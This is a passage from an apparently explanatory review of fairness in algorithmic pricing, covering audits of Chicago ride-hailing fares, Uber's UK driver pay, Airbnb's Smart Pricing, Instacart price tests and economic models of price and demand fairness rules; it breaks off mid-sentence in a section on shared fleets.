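Fares per mile were higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white, poor, young or educated residents. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the links with race and poverty are fairly small and the link with age is much stronger. If fares followed a normal distribution, an effect of 0.32 would put the average tract in the higher-fare group above about 63 per cent of tracts in the lower-fare group, and an effect of 0.69 would put it above about 75 per cent.

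The gap measured for a trait can vary widely with the threshold used to divide the tracts. When Pandey and Caliskan separated tracts with less than 5 per cent non-white residents from all the others, the gap was about 1.1 standard deviations. At a threshold of 60 per cent, it was about 0.15. Much of the link with race therefore seems to come from low fares in almost entirely white tracts. The p-values also call for some caution, because they are based on random groupings, which ignore the traffic and drivers that neighbouring tracts share. This can make a pattern look less likely to arise by chance than it is.

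### Trip length, traffic or the algorithm?

Pandey and Caliskan use the term "AI bias" for any difference in fares associated with the demographics of a neighbourhood. That definition includes differences that would arise even under a fixed tariff. Suppose a platform charges everyone $2 plus $1 a mile and 30 cents a minute, with no surge pricing. A six-mile trip that takes 18 minutes costs $13.40, or $2.23 a mile. A two-mile trip that takes 10 minutes costs $7, or $3.50 a mile. A neighbourhood of these short, slow trips would look 57 per cent more expensive per mile than one of the longer, faster trips, although both had the same tariff.

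The travel-time figures suggest that something like this happened in Chicago. In every row of the table, the trait is linked to time per mile in the same direction as it is to the ride-hailing fare for drop-offs, and usually about as strongly. Slow traffic could therefore account for much of the gap. The researchers did not compare trips of equal length and duration, so their results cannot separate the effect of surges from that of the ordinary charge for time.

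Demand is a less convincing explanation for the higher fares in poorer and non-white neighbourhoods. Across the city, fares were highest where trips were most frequent, as expected under surge pricing, but these neighbourhoods had fewer trips per square metre than others. Pandey and Caliskan suggest that these neighbourhoods may also have had few drivers. They cite reports of drivers avoiding areas with high crime, and an experiment in Boston in which drivers cancelled on passengers with African-American-sounding names more than twice as often as on those with white-sounding names. Bonuses may also have drawn drivers to other districts.

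They could not test these explanations because the companies do not publish where idle drivers are or how many requests fail. Even if they had confirmed a shortage of drivers, they could not have been sure why a fare was high, because a shortage raises pick-up costs as well as surge multipliers.

Taxi fares, which do not surge, are a partial comparison. They showed no significant link with race or poverty. Surge pricing could explain the contrast with Uber, but so could slow trips alone, if taxis charge less for time than Uber does. The Yellow Cab tariff that Pandey and Caliskan cite is $3.25 plus $2.25 a mile. The taxi data also cover only 820 tracts, and taxi passengers may make different journeys.

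Refused quotes probably bias the comparison in the other direction. The average fare paid is lower where more people turn down the expensive quotes, as with the $4 and $8 offers in the earlier example. So the gap in quoted fares between poor and rich areas of Chicago may have been larger than the gap in fares paid.

Without records of failed requests, an auditor cannot tell whether trips are few because interest is low, fares are high or cars are scarce. A price change with a known outside cause, such as Chicago's tax on ride-hailing trips, gives firmer evidence of how neighbourhoods respond to fares than the surges that Saxena and colleagues inferred.

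### A replica of the fare formula

Comparing ride-hailing and taxi fares for the same journey removes differences in trip length. But each passenger takes only one of the two, so the other fare has to be estimated with a model. In *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a linear regression on 81.3 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago, beginning in January 2023. They used it to predict the fare, excluding taxes, tolls and service fees, from the trip's distance, duration, starting time, pick-up point and drop-off point.

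Liu and colleagues' model explained 70 per cent of the variation in fares on trips held back from training, with a root-mean-square error of $5.35. They then used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost with a ride-hailing company. The whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the predicted fare was below the taxi fare for 14.83 per cent of these trips and above it for 0.89 per cent. They concluded that they had too little evidence to say that ride-hailing companies charged more than taxis.

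The comparison was inconclusive for the remaining 84 per cent or so of trips. If the intervals are based on the model's error of $5.35, they extend about $10.50 either side of the predicted fare. A $20 taxi ride would then count as cheaper than ride-hailing only if the model predicted a ride-hailing fare above $30.50, so a 50 per cent overcharge would go undetected.

The study's formal test is harder to interpret than these counts because Liu and colleagues state its null hypothesis in two conflicting ways. They first say that the average ride-hailing fare is at least as high as the taxi fare, and later that it is no higher. Failing to reject the null hypothesis would mean that they could not show ride-hailing to be cheaper under the first version, or more expensive under the second.

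The choice of taxi trips may also make the ride-hailing companies look better than they should. Some passengers take a taxi because the app is showing a surge. The model has no data on surges or idle drivers, so it predicts a fare closer to the ordinary one for those moments.

An auditor could adapt Liu and colleagues' method to compare neighbourhoods, which they did not do. The model would have to leave out location, or its predicted fares would already include any difference between neighbourhoods. If actual fares in one district were then consistently higher than predicted, residents there would be paying more than distance, duration and time of day could explain. The auditor would still need data on drivers to find out whether a shortage of them was the reason.

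### How Uber and its drivers split the fare

Fares alone don't show who receives the money. Uber drivers in Britain can find out more, because data protection law entitles them to a copy of the company's records on them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used drivers' requests for these records to collect data on more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers.

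Uber used to calculate British fares from time and distance and keep a fixed 20%, later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced what it calls dynamic pricing, beginning in London. It now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, so its share varies from trip to trip. It keeps more than half of the fare on some trips and pays the driver more than the passenger paid on others.

Uber's average share of fares stayed at 25 per cent, as the company had said, while the median rose to 29 per cent. Yet the amount left to Uber after driver pay, for each hour a driver spent on trips, rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Binns and colleagues attribute this to Uber keeping a larger percentage of expensive fares.

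For example, if Uber takes 25 per cent of a £10 fare and of a £30 fare, it keeps £10 in total. If it takes 10 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second, the average of the two percentages is still 25, but Uber keeps £13.

This pattern affects what a fairness rule would cost. Suppose a rule lowered the £30 fare to £27 while the driver's pay stayed at £18 and both passengers still travelled. Total revenue would fall 7.5 per cent, from £40 to £37, but Uber's cut would fall 23 per cent, from £13 to £10.

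Drivers did not share in the gain. Their average hourly pay after inflation, counting all the time they were logged in and available, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures are before fuel, insurance and other vehicle costs. Of 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

The new system directly changed how Uber divides each fare, but the fall in pay may have other causes. Drivers in the study's workshops said Uber had recruited many new drivers, which would leave everyone waiting longer between trips. Passenger demand and traffic may have changed too. The researchers say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. Their sample is also small compared with Uber's 100,000 British drivers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to join. The records lack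 usable fares for the year before the change, so the comparison of Uber's share relies on an earlier period that includes the pandemic.

### Airbnb's pricing tool

Airbnb hosts set their own prices, but since November 2015 the company has offered them Smart Pricing, a free tool that adjusts the nightly price automatically. *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (Zhang, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) examines how the tool affected the earnings of Black and white hosts. Fairness here concerns sellers rather than customers.

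The researchers followed 9,396 properties in seven US cities from July 2015 to August 2017. Airbnb does not publish hosts' race, so they inferred it from profile photos. Their image classifier was right 92.5 per cent of the time, according to the study's supplement, *Web Appendix for Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*

Before the tool existed, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with comparable properties and locations. Both groups charged similar prices, but demand for Black hosts' properties was 20 per cent lower, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021). The researchers took this as a sign of racial bias among guests.

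Hosts who adopted the tool lowered their prices by 5.7 per cent on average and earned 8.6 per cent more. Black adopters gained $13.92 a night and white adopters $5.22, according to the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, and the earnings gap among adopters shrank by 71.3 per cent. The tool reduced prices by similar amounts for both groups, but guests responded more strongly to Black hosts' lower prices. Occupancy rose by about 14 percentage points for Black hosts and 6 for white hosts.

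Airbnb's pricing tool does not use race, so it recommends the same price to Black and white hosts who are otherwise similar. Because guests are more sensitive to the prices of Black hosts, a price based on pooled data is likely to be too high for Black hosts and too low for white ones. As a result, Black hosts who adopted the tool earned less than they could have. US law forbids Airbnb from using race to correct this. The researchers considered substitutes such as local education levels and access to public transport, but these predicted a host's race only weakly, and using them could also create legal problems.

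Black hosts were also 41 per cent less likely to adopt the tool. The appendix's figures imply adoption rates of about 15 per cent among Black hosts and 24 per cent among white hosts. Across all hosts, including those who did not adopt the tool, the earnings gap grew after its introduction, to $14.30 according to the trade publication ShortTermRentalz. The researchers attribute the increase to the difference in adoption.

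That explanation does not quite fit the numbers. A gain of $13.92 for 15 per cent of Black hosts averages about $2 across all Black hosts, while a gain of $5.22 for 24 per cent of white hosts averages about $1.25 across all white hosts. These gains alone should have narrowed the overall gap slightly, so something else must have widened it. Adopters who cut their prices may have taken bookings from non-adopters, who were more likely to be Black, or demand may have changed for unrelated reasons over the two years.

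The estimates of these gains also have weaknesses. Hosts chose whether to use the tool, so Zhang and colleagues weighted the sample to make adopters and non-adopters similar in property, location and other observed traits, then compared how their earnings changed. The weighting cannot account for differences that the data don't capture, such as how much effort a host was planning to make. The researchers also relied on a data company's estimates of which nights guests had booked and which the host had blocked. They could not check the company's reported error of at most 5 per cent.

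On Airbnb's host forum, supporters of the tool said it saved them time. Critics distrusted it or thought its prices were too low. A company spokesperson told Tech Brew (2021) that the number of active US listings using the tool had risen by more than 50 per cent in three years, and that Airbnb planned to examine how use of the tool varied by perceived race.

### Different prices for the same groceries

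Auditors of Instacart, a US grocery-delivery platform, could avoid most of the problems of comparing trips, because many people can check the price of the same item at the same moment. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports five such tests, run in September 2025 by an advocacy group, a consumer organisation and a nonprofit news outlet at three Safeway and two Target shops. In each test, volunteers simultaneously added the same 18 to 20 items from one shop to their baskets and took screenshots of the prices. Most volunteers chose to collect the order, so delivery costs could not explain any differences.

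Of 437 participants, 193 submitted usable data. About 74 per cent of the items appeared at more than one price, and some at five different prices. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost between $3.99 and $4.79. For items with more than one price, the highest was on average 13 per cent above the lowest. These differences partly cancelled out across a basket, and its total varied by about 7 per cent.

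The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices and a shopper's age, race, gender or income. In one test, 14 people sat in the same room, and their prices varied in much the same way as those shown to people who had joined online from different places. Both results fit the programme's stated purpose, which Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) describes as helping retailers learn what customers would pay. A retailer can learn this by varying prices at random.

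Random prices can satisfy Kallus and Zhou's marginal price parity, but the tests of Instacart's prices were too small to show that they did. The tests averaged 39 shoppers each, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of one or two per cent between groups. The volunteers were also not representative of the US population.

Groundwork Collaborative calculates that a 7 per cent difference could amount to about $1,200 a year for a family of four. That is the gap between a family that always gets the high prices and one that always gets the low ones. If Instacart picked new prices at random for each order, most of the difference would average out over a year. Tests at a single moment cannot show whether the same people kept getting high prices.

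Audits also cannot show how a retailer would use what it learned from a price experiment. A retailer can vary prices at random to find out which products, shops or customers are least sensitive to price, and it could later charge more in those cases. Elmachtoub and colleagues cite a 2026 field experiment by Quan and co-authors, which found that greater availability of consumer data increased price discrimination and that regulation reduced it.

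Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the report appeared. It still lets retailers and food brands test different discounts on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Two shoppers may therefore see the same list price but pay different amounts, so a new audit would have to record discounts as well as prices.

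## Theory of fairness rules when supply is unlimited

Researchers can use a mathematical model, but not an audit, to compare what a platform would earn with and without a fairness rule. Cohen and colleagues make this comparison for the seller described earlier, which knows demand in both groups and can serve everyone willing to pay. They also assume the seller has no competitors.

In this model, a fairness rule can never raise profit, because the seller could have chosen the fair prices without it. The remaining questions are how much profit the seller loses and whether customers gain more than that.

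### Full equality in two neighbourhoods

The table shows three of the rules applied in full (α = 1) to the earlier example of two equally large neighbourhoods. Residents value a ride at up to $10 in one and up to $20 in the other, and the cost per ride is $4. Each dollar total is the sum of the amounts for one average resident of each neighbourhood.

| Rule | Fares (poorer, richer) | Market shares (poorer, richer) | Revenue | Profit | Consumer surplus | Social welfare |
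|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.00, $12.00 | 0.30, 0.40 | $6.90 | $4.10 | $2.05 | $6.15 |
| Equal prices | $8.67, $8.67 | 0.13, 0.57 | $6.07 | $3.27 | $3.30 | $6.57 |
| Equal market shares | $6.33, $12.67 | 0.37, 0.37 | $6.97 | $4.03 | $2.02 | $6.05 |
| Equal surplus | $5.67, $13.88 | 0.43, 0.31 | $6.70 | $3.75 | $1.87 | $5.62 |

Requiring equal prices costs the platform 20 per cent of its profit, requiring equal surplus costs 8.6 per cent, and requiring equal market shares costs 1.6 per cent. Equal market shares raise revenue by 1 per cent because the platform sells more rides, but supplying the extra rides costs more than they bring in. A study that reported only revenue would therefore miss the loss from this rule.

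### Why a little price fairness is cheap

A small move away from the most profitable fare loses little profit, but each further dollar loses more. A change of *x* dollars reduces profit per resident by *x*²/10 dollars in the poorer neighbourhood and *x*²/20 dollars in the richer one. To close the price gap, the platform therefore changes the richer neighbourhood's fare more, cutting it by $3.33 and raising the poorer one's by $1.67.

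At any fairness level α, profit falls by $0.83α² and social welfare rises by $0.83α − $0.42α². Removing half of the price gap costs 5 per cent of profit, a quarter of what removing the whole gap costs, but achieves three quarters of the welfare gain. Cohen and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for linear demand, as long as some people in each group still buy.

Welfare rises although the total number of rides stays the same. The rule takes rides from people in the poorer neighbourhood who value them at $7 to $8.67 and gives the same number to people in the richer neighbourhood who value them at $8.67 to $12. Schmalensee (1981) and Varian (1985) showed that charging groups different prices can raise welfare only if it increases total sales, which it does not do here.

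But this improvement leaves the poorer neighbourhood worse off. Its market share falls from 30 to 13 per cent and its consumer surplus from $0.45 to $0.09 per resident, while surplus in the richer neighbourhood rises from $1.60 to $3.21.

The platform could also satisfy an equal-price rule by charging $12 everywhere and giving up on the poorer neighbourhood. That would earn it $3.20, only 7 cents less than the $3.27 it earns at $8.67. Cohen and colleagues derive the fairness level above which giving up becomes more profitable:

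√[(*d*₀*b*₁ + *d*₁*b*₀) / (*d*₁*b*₀)] × (*b*₀ − *c*) / (*b*₁ − *b*₀).

Here *d* is the size of a group, *b* its highest valuation and *c* the cost of supply. The subscript 0 marks the group with lower valuations. In the example, the formula gives 1.04. Since α cannot exceed 1, the platform keeps serving both neighbourhoods.

This would reverse if the richer neighbourhood had only 20 per cent more residents, because the threshold would fall to 0.98. Under full price equality, the fare would be $12 everywhere and nobody in the poorer neighbourhood would ride. Profit and social welfare would both be 19 per cent lower than with no rule, and no passenger would be better off. But welfare would be highest just below the threshold. In Cohen and colleagues' own illustration, where the group with higher valuations is nearly twice as large and its highest valuation is 4.5 times the other's, the threshold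 is only about 0.2. A regulator who doesn't know the demand curves well would therefore be wise to stop well short of full equality.

The rule on non-buyers' valuations offers some protection against this. If the richer neighbourhood had 20 per cent more residents, a platform under that rule could abandon the poorer one only if it also cut the richer one's fare to $10. It would earn more by charging $8.88 in both and keeping some riders in each. Cohen and colleagues prove that this rule always raises welfare when demand is linear, although at some fairness levels the seller may still abandon a group.

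They also solved the model numerically for three other shapes of demand and found that a little price fairness usually raised welfare, but too much could reduce it. With three or more groups, a price rule that drives one group out of the market may raise or lower total welfare.

### Why equal market shares lower welfare

An equal-share rule increases the total number of rides in the example by about 5 per cent. The poorer neighbourhood gains two rides for every one the richer neighbourhood loses. But each new ride is worth about $6.67 to the person who takes it, or $2.67 more than it costs, while each lost ride was worth about $12.33, or $8.33 more than it cost. The gain from two new rides is therefore smaller than the loss from one lost ride.

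Cohen and colleagues prove that with linear demand, any amount of demand fairness or surplus fairness lowers social welfare. In calculations, they found that demand fairness also lowers welfare with exponential and logistic demand, but could either raise or lower it with log-log demand.

These conclusions depend on counting every dollar equally, whoever receives it. In the example, equal market shares raise surplus in the poorer neighbourhood by $0.22 and reduce surplus in the richer one by $0.26 and profit by $0.07. The rule therefore raises weighted welfare if a dollar of surplus for a poorer resident counts for more than about $1.45 elsewhere. Equal prices lower weighted welfare once that dollar counts for more than about $2.15. At a weight of 2, both rules raise weighted welfare, but equal shares raise it by more and cost the platform less than a tenth as much profit. The theorems about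 welfare are thus a weak argument against demand fairness for anyone who wants to help poorer residents.

Demand fairness can also be impossible if the seller may not price by group. Suppose a rule compares two income groups, but the platform may set fares only by neighbourhood, and both groups live in both neighbourhoods. Cohen and colleagues give an example of this kind in which the groups' average market shares are 42 and 57 per cent. Changing either fare changes both averages by the same amount, so no ordinary change in fares can narrow the gap. A ban on using group data in pricing could therefore prevent a platform from meeting a target for equal access.

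### Rules as subsidies and charges

A platform can follow a fairness rule without a hard limit in its software, by changing what the software maximises. To equalise market shares, it would maximise

profit − λ(*q*₂ − *q*₁),

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the market shares in the poorer and richer neighbourhoods and λ is a weight. Writing profit as fare minus cost, times market share, gives

(*p*₁ − 4 + λ)*q*₁ + (*p*₂ − 4 − λ)*q*₂.

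This is the profit of a platform that receives a subsidy of λ for every ride in the poorer neighbourhood and pays a charge of λ for every ride in the richer one. The platform passes on half of each, which lowers the poorer neighbourhood's fare by λ/2 and raises the richer one's by λ/2. At λ = $1.33 the fares are $6.33 and $12.67, the same as under the equal-share rule. A city could produce these fares with a real subsidy and a real charge. Ridership would be equal in the two neighbourhoods, so the charges would cover the full cost of the subsidies.

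The weight also measures the rule's marginal cost. Closing the first percentage point of the gap in market share costs the platform less than 0.1 cents per pair of residents, while closing the last costs about 1.3 cents.

Price fairness looks much less attractive by the same calculation. An equal-price rule that leads to a fare of $8.67 in both neighbourhoods has the same effect on fares as charging the platform $3.33 for each ride in the poorer neighbourhood and paying it $6.67 for each ride in the richer one. Few cities would adopt such a scheme openly.

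A regulator could instead fine the platform for the price gap. In the example, a fine of 33 cents per dollar of gap for each pair of residents would be enough to make equal prices the most profitable choice. On the original gap of $5 the fine would be $1.67, or 41 per cent of profit, though a platform that equalised its prices would not pay it. Researchers commonly assume fines on this scale. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (2021) assumes that the penalty for a violation is comparable to the profit from one selling period.

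*Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (2024) considers firms that voluntarily put weight on fairness. Each of its four firms serves two groups of consumers. The paper compares the prices that maximise profit alone with those that maximise a mixture of profit and fairness. The fairness score depends on the gap between the two groups' probabilities of buying.

A limit and a weight give the same prices only when demand is known well enough to choose the right weight. If demand changes, a limit holds the gap fixed at a varying cost, whereas a fixed subsidy has a predictable cost per ride but lets the gap change. The two can also differ near the point where a platform stops serving a neighbourhood, because a small change in the weight may make fares jump there.

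### Limits on the range of personal prices

A platform that knew each passenger's valuation could charge exactly that amount whenever it covered the $4 cost, which economists call perfect price discrimination. In the example, 60 per cent of the poorer neighbourhood and 80 per cent of the richer one would ride. Social welfare would be $8.20, the highest possible, but all of it would be profit.

*Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from this extreme case and studies two caps. A difference cap limits the gap between the highest and lowest prices. A ratio cap limits the highest profit margin (price minus cost) to a multiple of the lowest. Under either cap, the seller chooses a lowest and a highest price. Customers whose valuations fall between the two pay their full valuation, those with higher valuations pay the highest price and keep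 the difference, and those with lower valuations do not buy.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for common types of demand, a tighter cap of either kind raises consumer surplus but lowers profit and total welfare. In the example, a difference cap of $4 across both neighbourhoods would lead to fares from $7 to $11. Profit would fall from $8.20 to $5.50, consumer surplus would rise from zero to $2.03, and welfare would fall to $7.53. The whole gain in surplus would go to the richer neighbourhood, because nobody in the poorer one values a ride at more than $11. Market share in the poorer neighbourhood would halve to 30 per cent, so poorer consumers would be served worse even though consumers gain on average.

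They also prove that if the two caps give consumers the same surplus, the seller earns at least as much profit under the difference cap as under the ratio cap. In the example, a ratio cap that produced the same $2.03 of surplus would allow fares from $8.58 to $11. Profit would be $4.60 instead of $5.50, and only 14 per cent of the poorer neighbourhood would ride. The ratio cap has a practical advantage, since one number can apply to both cheap and expensive products. Tightening it also continues to help consumers when a few customers have extremely high valuations, whereas tightening a difference cap may not.

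Because the two studies start from different prices, these results seem to contradict Cohen and colleagues' finding that price fairness can raise welfare. The tightest possible cap leads to the same single fare of $8.67 and the same welfare of $6.57. That welfare is higher than the $6.15 from charging one fare per neighbourhood but lower than the $8.20 under perfect discrimination. Whether equal prices raise or lower welfare therefore depends on how precisely the platform targets its prices today.

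Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off between profit and consumer surplus in demand curves fitted to surveys about soft drinks, cake and a vaccine, and to 208,085 US car-loan applications. This supports the theory only modestly, because the calculations assume that the sellers know every customer's valuation.

### Equal price distributions

A cap on the range of prices still allows one group to face most of the high prices. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, study a price parity rule, which requires the distribution of prices to be the same for each group among customers who cost the same to serve. The seller again knows every customer's valuation.

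If the groups are equally large, the seller can satisfy the rule by pairing each customer in one group with a customer in the other and quoting both the same price. Suppose a ride costs the seller $4 and the two customers in a pair value it at $9 and $10. At a price of $9, the seller sells to both and makes a profit of $10, while at $10 it sells to only one and makes $6. But if the customers value the ride at $6 and $16, the seller makes $4 at the lower price and $12 at the higher one. The seller therefore charges the lower valuation when the two are close and the higher one when they are far apart.

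Profit then depends on who is paired with whom. Strack and Yang solve this as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the best way to match one distribution to another. In their solution, the seller pairs many of the customers with the highest valuations with people in the other group who have very low ones. The high-valuation customers pay their full valuation, while the people they are paired with see a price they would never accept. Only some customers with intermediate valuations gain from the rule, because they get a price below what they would have paid.

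The seller loses little under the rule. In one illustration, with no cost of supply, equally large groups and exponential valuations, the seller captures at least 95 per cent of the total possible surplus, compared with less than 40 per cent under a single price for everyone. Strack and Yang prove that the seller can always keep more than half. If one group's potential gains from trade are 40 per cent higher than the other's, the seller can keep at least 77 per cent.

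In some markets the rule has no effect on profit. Suppose a ride in the two neighbourhoods cost $5. Half of the poorer residents would then value a ride at less than its cost, so the platform would lose nothing by quoting them fares they would refuse, such as the $10 to $20 it charges the top half of the richer neighbourhood. It could also show richer residents with valuations below $5 some of the fares it charges in the poorer neighbourhood. Every rider would still pay their full valuation, but the two neighbourhoods would see identical distributions of quotes, so an auditor who compared only quotes would find no difference between them.

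A stricter rule would also require the groups to match in purchases and prices paid. Strack and Yang find that this helps the group with higher valuations and hurts the group with lower ones. To equalise purchases, the seller ranks the people within each group by valuation, pairs those of the same rank across groups and charges both the lower of their two valuations. The lower-valuation group then pays everything it is willing to pay. If that group has low valuations because it is poor, the stricter rule harms the people it is probably meant to protect.

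Members of larger groups keep less surplus because the seller fits prices more closely to them. A small minority may therefore gain more per person than a large one, whichever group has the higher valuations.

### Fairness in the demand estimate or in the price

A real platform must estimate demand from past sales before setting prices. Elmachtoub and colleagues ask whether it should apply a fairness rule when estimating demand or when setting prices. Under the pricing-stage method, the platform estimates demand as accurately as it can and then chooses the most profitable fair prices. Under the estimation-stage method, it considers only demand estimates that would lead a profit-maximising seller to charge fair prices, and picks the one that best fits past sales.

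The estimation-stage method lets a company keep its pricing software and sales targets unchanged, but it distorts the demand estimates by design. The pricing-stage method does not distort the estimates, and it lets the company change α without estimating demand again.

The two methods can produce quite different fares, even at the same fairness level. Suppose the platform knows how many potential customers each neighbourhood has and has tried the same range of fares in both. Residents of the poorer neighbourhood are twice as sensitive to price. Under the pricing-stage method, a dollar's change in fare costs twice as much profit there as in the richer neighbourhood. Under the estimation-stage method, it worsens the fit to past sales 16 times as much, because this penalty grows with the fourth power of price sensitivity. Each method moves the fare less where movement costs more:

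| Change needed | Method | Poorer neighbourhood | Richer neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the price gap by a small amount, per dollar | Pricing stage | Fare rises 33 cents | Fare falls 67 cents |
| | Estimation stage | Fare rises 6 cents | Fare falls 94 cents |
| Narrow the gap in market share by a small amount, per percentage point | Pricing stage | Share rises 0.67 points | Share falls 0.33 points |
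| | Estimation stage | Share rises 0.20 points | Share falls 0.80 points |

The estimation-stage method therefore leaves both fares lower under price fairness, which is better for customers, and higher under demand fairness. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove this for small fairness levels when the two groups have equal market sizes and similar past prices. With other data, the ranking can reverse.

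They also warn against making a model equally accurate for each group, a common approach in machine learning. The model already fits the group it predicts badly as well as it can, so it can only equalize accuracy by predicting the other group worse. It can do this by overstating that other group's sensitivity to price, which leads to lower prices, or by understating it, which leads to higher ones. Both errors satisfy the rule, and standard software returns one of them regardless of which is better for customers.

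Elmachtoub and colleagues tested the two methods on a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection, at a randomly chosen price. They kept the 1,151 people who had not been vaccinated, split them into two groups at an income of 20,000 kronor and assumed a cost of 50 kronor per dose. They then fitted a demand model to the answers and used it to simulate purchases. The table shows changes relative to pricing without a fairness rule, at α = 1, for the fifth of the sample held back for testing. The ceiling and floor are the Rawlsian rules described earlier.

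| Rule | Method | Profit | Consumer surplus | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average prices | Estimation stage | −0.7% | +6.9% | +2.7% |
| | Pricing stage | −0.04% | −0.05% | −0.05% |
| Equal average market shares | Estimation stage | −6.9% | +11.3% | +1.3% |
| | Pricing stage | −0.4% | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| Price ceiling | Estimation stage | −12.5% | +55.8% | +18.1% |
| | Pricing stage | −5.2% | +32.5% | +11.7% |
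| Floor on market share | Estimation stage | −43.5% | +113.2% | +26.7% |
| | Pricing stage | −0.9% | +4.3% | +1.4% |

Requiring equal average prices costs far less here than the 20 per cent in the ride-hailing example. One likely reason is that the income groups' average prices were already close, and the loss grows with the square of the gap between them. The floor and the ceiling cost more because they protect every individual, and the estimation-stage method meets them by shifting everyone's price, not just the highest prices.

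Elmachtoub and colleagues conclude that when the goal is equal market shares, the pricing-stage method is better for both the seller and its customers. Their results support this up to α = 0.8. At α = 0.4, for example, the estimation-stage method reduced profit by 11 per cent and consumer surplus by 43 per cent, while the pricing-stage method changed both by 0.1 per cent or less. At full equality, however, the estimation-stage method gave customers more surplus, as the table shows. This large change in surplus suggests that the estimation-stage method's effects are hard to predict. The researchers chose the demand model for the simulated buyers, so the percentages are better evidence about the two methods than about real vaccine sales.

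### When a rule might raise profit

The argument that a fairness rule can never raise profit assumes that the seller knows demand, has no competitors and serves customers who care only about their own price, and each of these assumptions can fail.

A seller that misjudges demand may charge too much, and a rule that lowers the price can then correct the mistake. In one of Elmachtoub and colleagues' examples, the seller underestimates a group's price sensitivity by 7 per cent and charges 2.16 when the best price is 2.00. A ceiling of 2.00 would raise its profit from that group, but only by 0.6 per cent. In the vaccine study, a price ceiling never added more than 0.01 per cent to profit. These gains are small because profit changes little near the best price. A rule can also reduce profit if it pushes a price further in the wrong direction, and a regulator will rarely know whether a platform's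 price is too high or too low.

Competition can have a much larger effect. Thisse and Vives (1988), whom Strack and Yang cite, showed that consumers can be better off when two competing sellers set personal prices than when each charges a single price. Suppose two ride-hailing platforms each have a cost of $4 per ride and everyone takes a ride with one of them. Some passengers would pay up to $6 extra for the first platform, others up to $6 extra for the second, and preferences are spread evenly in between. With personal prices, each platform offers rides at cost to passengers who prefer its rival, which limits what the rival can charge them. The average fare is $7. If each platform must charge everyone the same fare, it can only offer a discount to its rival's customers by giving its own customers the same discount. Both platforms therefore compete less hard, and the fare rises to $10. The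 single-price rule doubles their average profit per ride from $3 to $6.

An equal-price rule between neighbourhoods could work the same way if each platform were strong in a different neighbourhood. It might not if both platforms found the same neighbourhood more profitable. Other research suggests that results for a single seller may not carry over to competitive markets. Li and Jain (2016), cited by Cohen and colleagues, found that customers' concern for fairness can raise two competing sellers' profits and reduce consumer surplus. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* cites 2022 work by Yang and co-authors on how competition interacts with price-fairness rules.

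Customers may also resent paying more than others. Su and Li (2026), in *Consumer Fairness Concerns and Price Discrimination of Two-Sided Platforms*, model a monopoly platform that charges both consumers and sellers for each transaction. Consumers with high valuations lose an extra γ in satisfaction for every dollar they pay above what other consumers pay. A discount for the other consumers therefore drives away some of those with high valuations, so the platform narrows the price gap even without a fairness rule.

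Equal prices cost the platform much less when this resentment is added to the two-neighbourhood example. With γ = 0.5, a richer resident who pays $12 while others pay $7 behaves as if the fare were $14.50. The platform's most profitable fares become about $7.75 and $9.96, a gap of $2.21 instead of $5, and an equal-price rule would reduce its profit by 7 per cent instead of 20 per cent. If the platform did not notice the resentment and still charged $7 and $12, its profit would be only $3.10, and the rule would raise it to $3.27.

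Su and Li also find that a platform narrows its price gaps more when it can earn more from sellers, because each consumer it drives away also costs it a seller's fee. If that income is large enough, the platform charges all consumers the same price. In ride-hailing, the drivers are the sellers, so a platform that takes a large cut from them would have more reason not to annoy passengers.

As evidence, Su and Li compare two food-delivery companies. Takeaway.com charges all consumers a flat rate, while US lawmakers have accused Uber Eats of tailoring its prices. Su and Li say Takeaway.com earns more from restaurants, as their theory would predict. But the delivery commissions they report overlap, at about 20 to 25 per cent for Takeaway.com and 15 to 30 per cent for Uber Eats. The companies also differ in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the theory but does not test it. Passengers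 must also know what others pay to feel resentment, which is difficult when each sees only their own upfront price.

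## Theory of fairness rules when neighbourhoods share a fleet

Cohen and colleagues assume that the seller never runs out of rides. When two neighbourhoods share a limited fleet, a fare change in one also affects availability in the other. Elmachtoub and Kim prove that, in the simplest such market, a rule to narrow the gap in access leaves both the platform and its customers worse off.

### Why the platform serves fewer people

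In Elmachtoub and Kim's basic model, *K* vehicles travel between two locations. Every trip starts at one location, ends at the other and takes no time. Potential customers appear at location *i* at a rate of Λᵢ an hour, and a fraction *q*ᵢ of them accept the fare there, so the demand rate is λᵢ = Λᵢ*q*ᵢ. Availability, Πᵢ, is the fraction of these customers who get a vehicle, so λᵢΠᵢ customers an hour are served. The platform has no cost per trip and sets the two fares to maximise revenue.

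Vehicles would pile up at one location if more trips went one way than the other. In the long run the two flows must therefore be equal:

λ₁Π₁ = λ₂Π₂ = *g*,

where *g* is the number of trips an hour in each direction. Access is market share multiplied by availability, so

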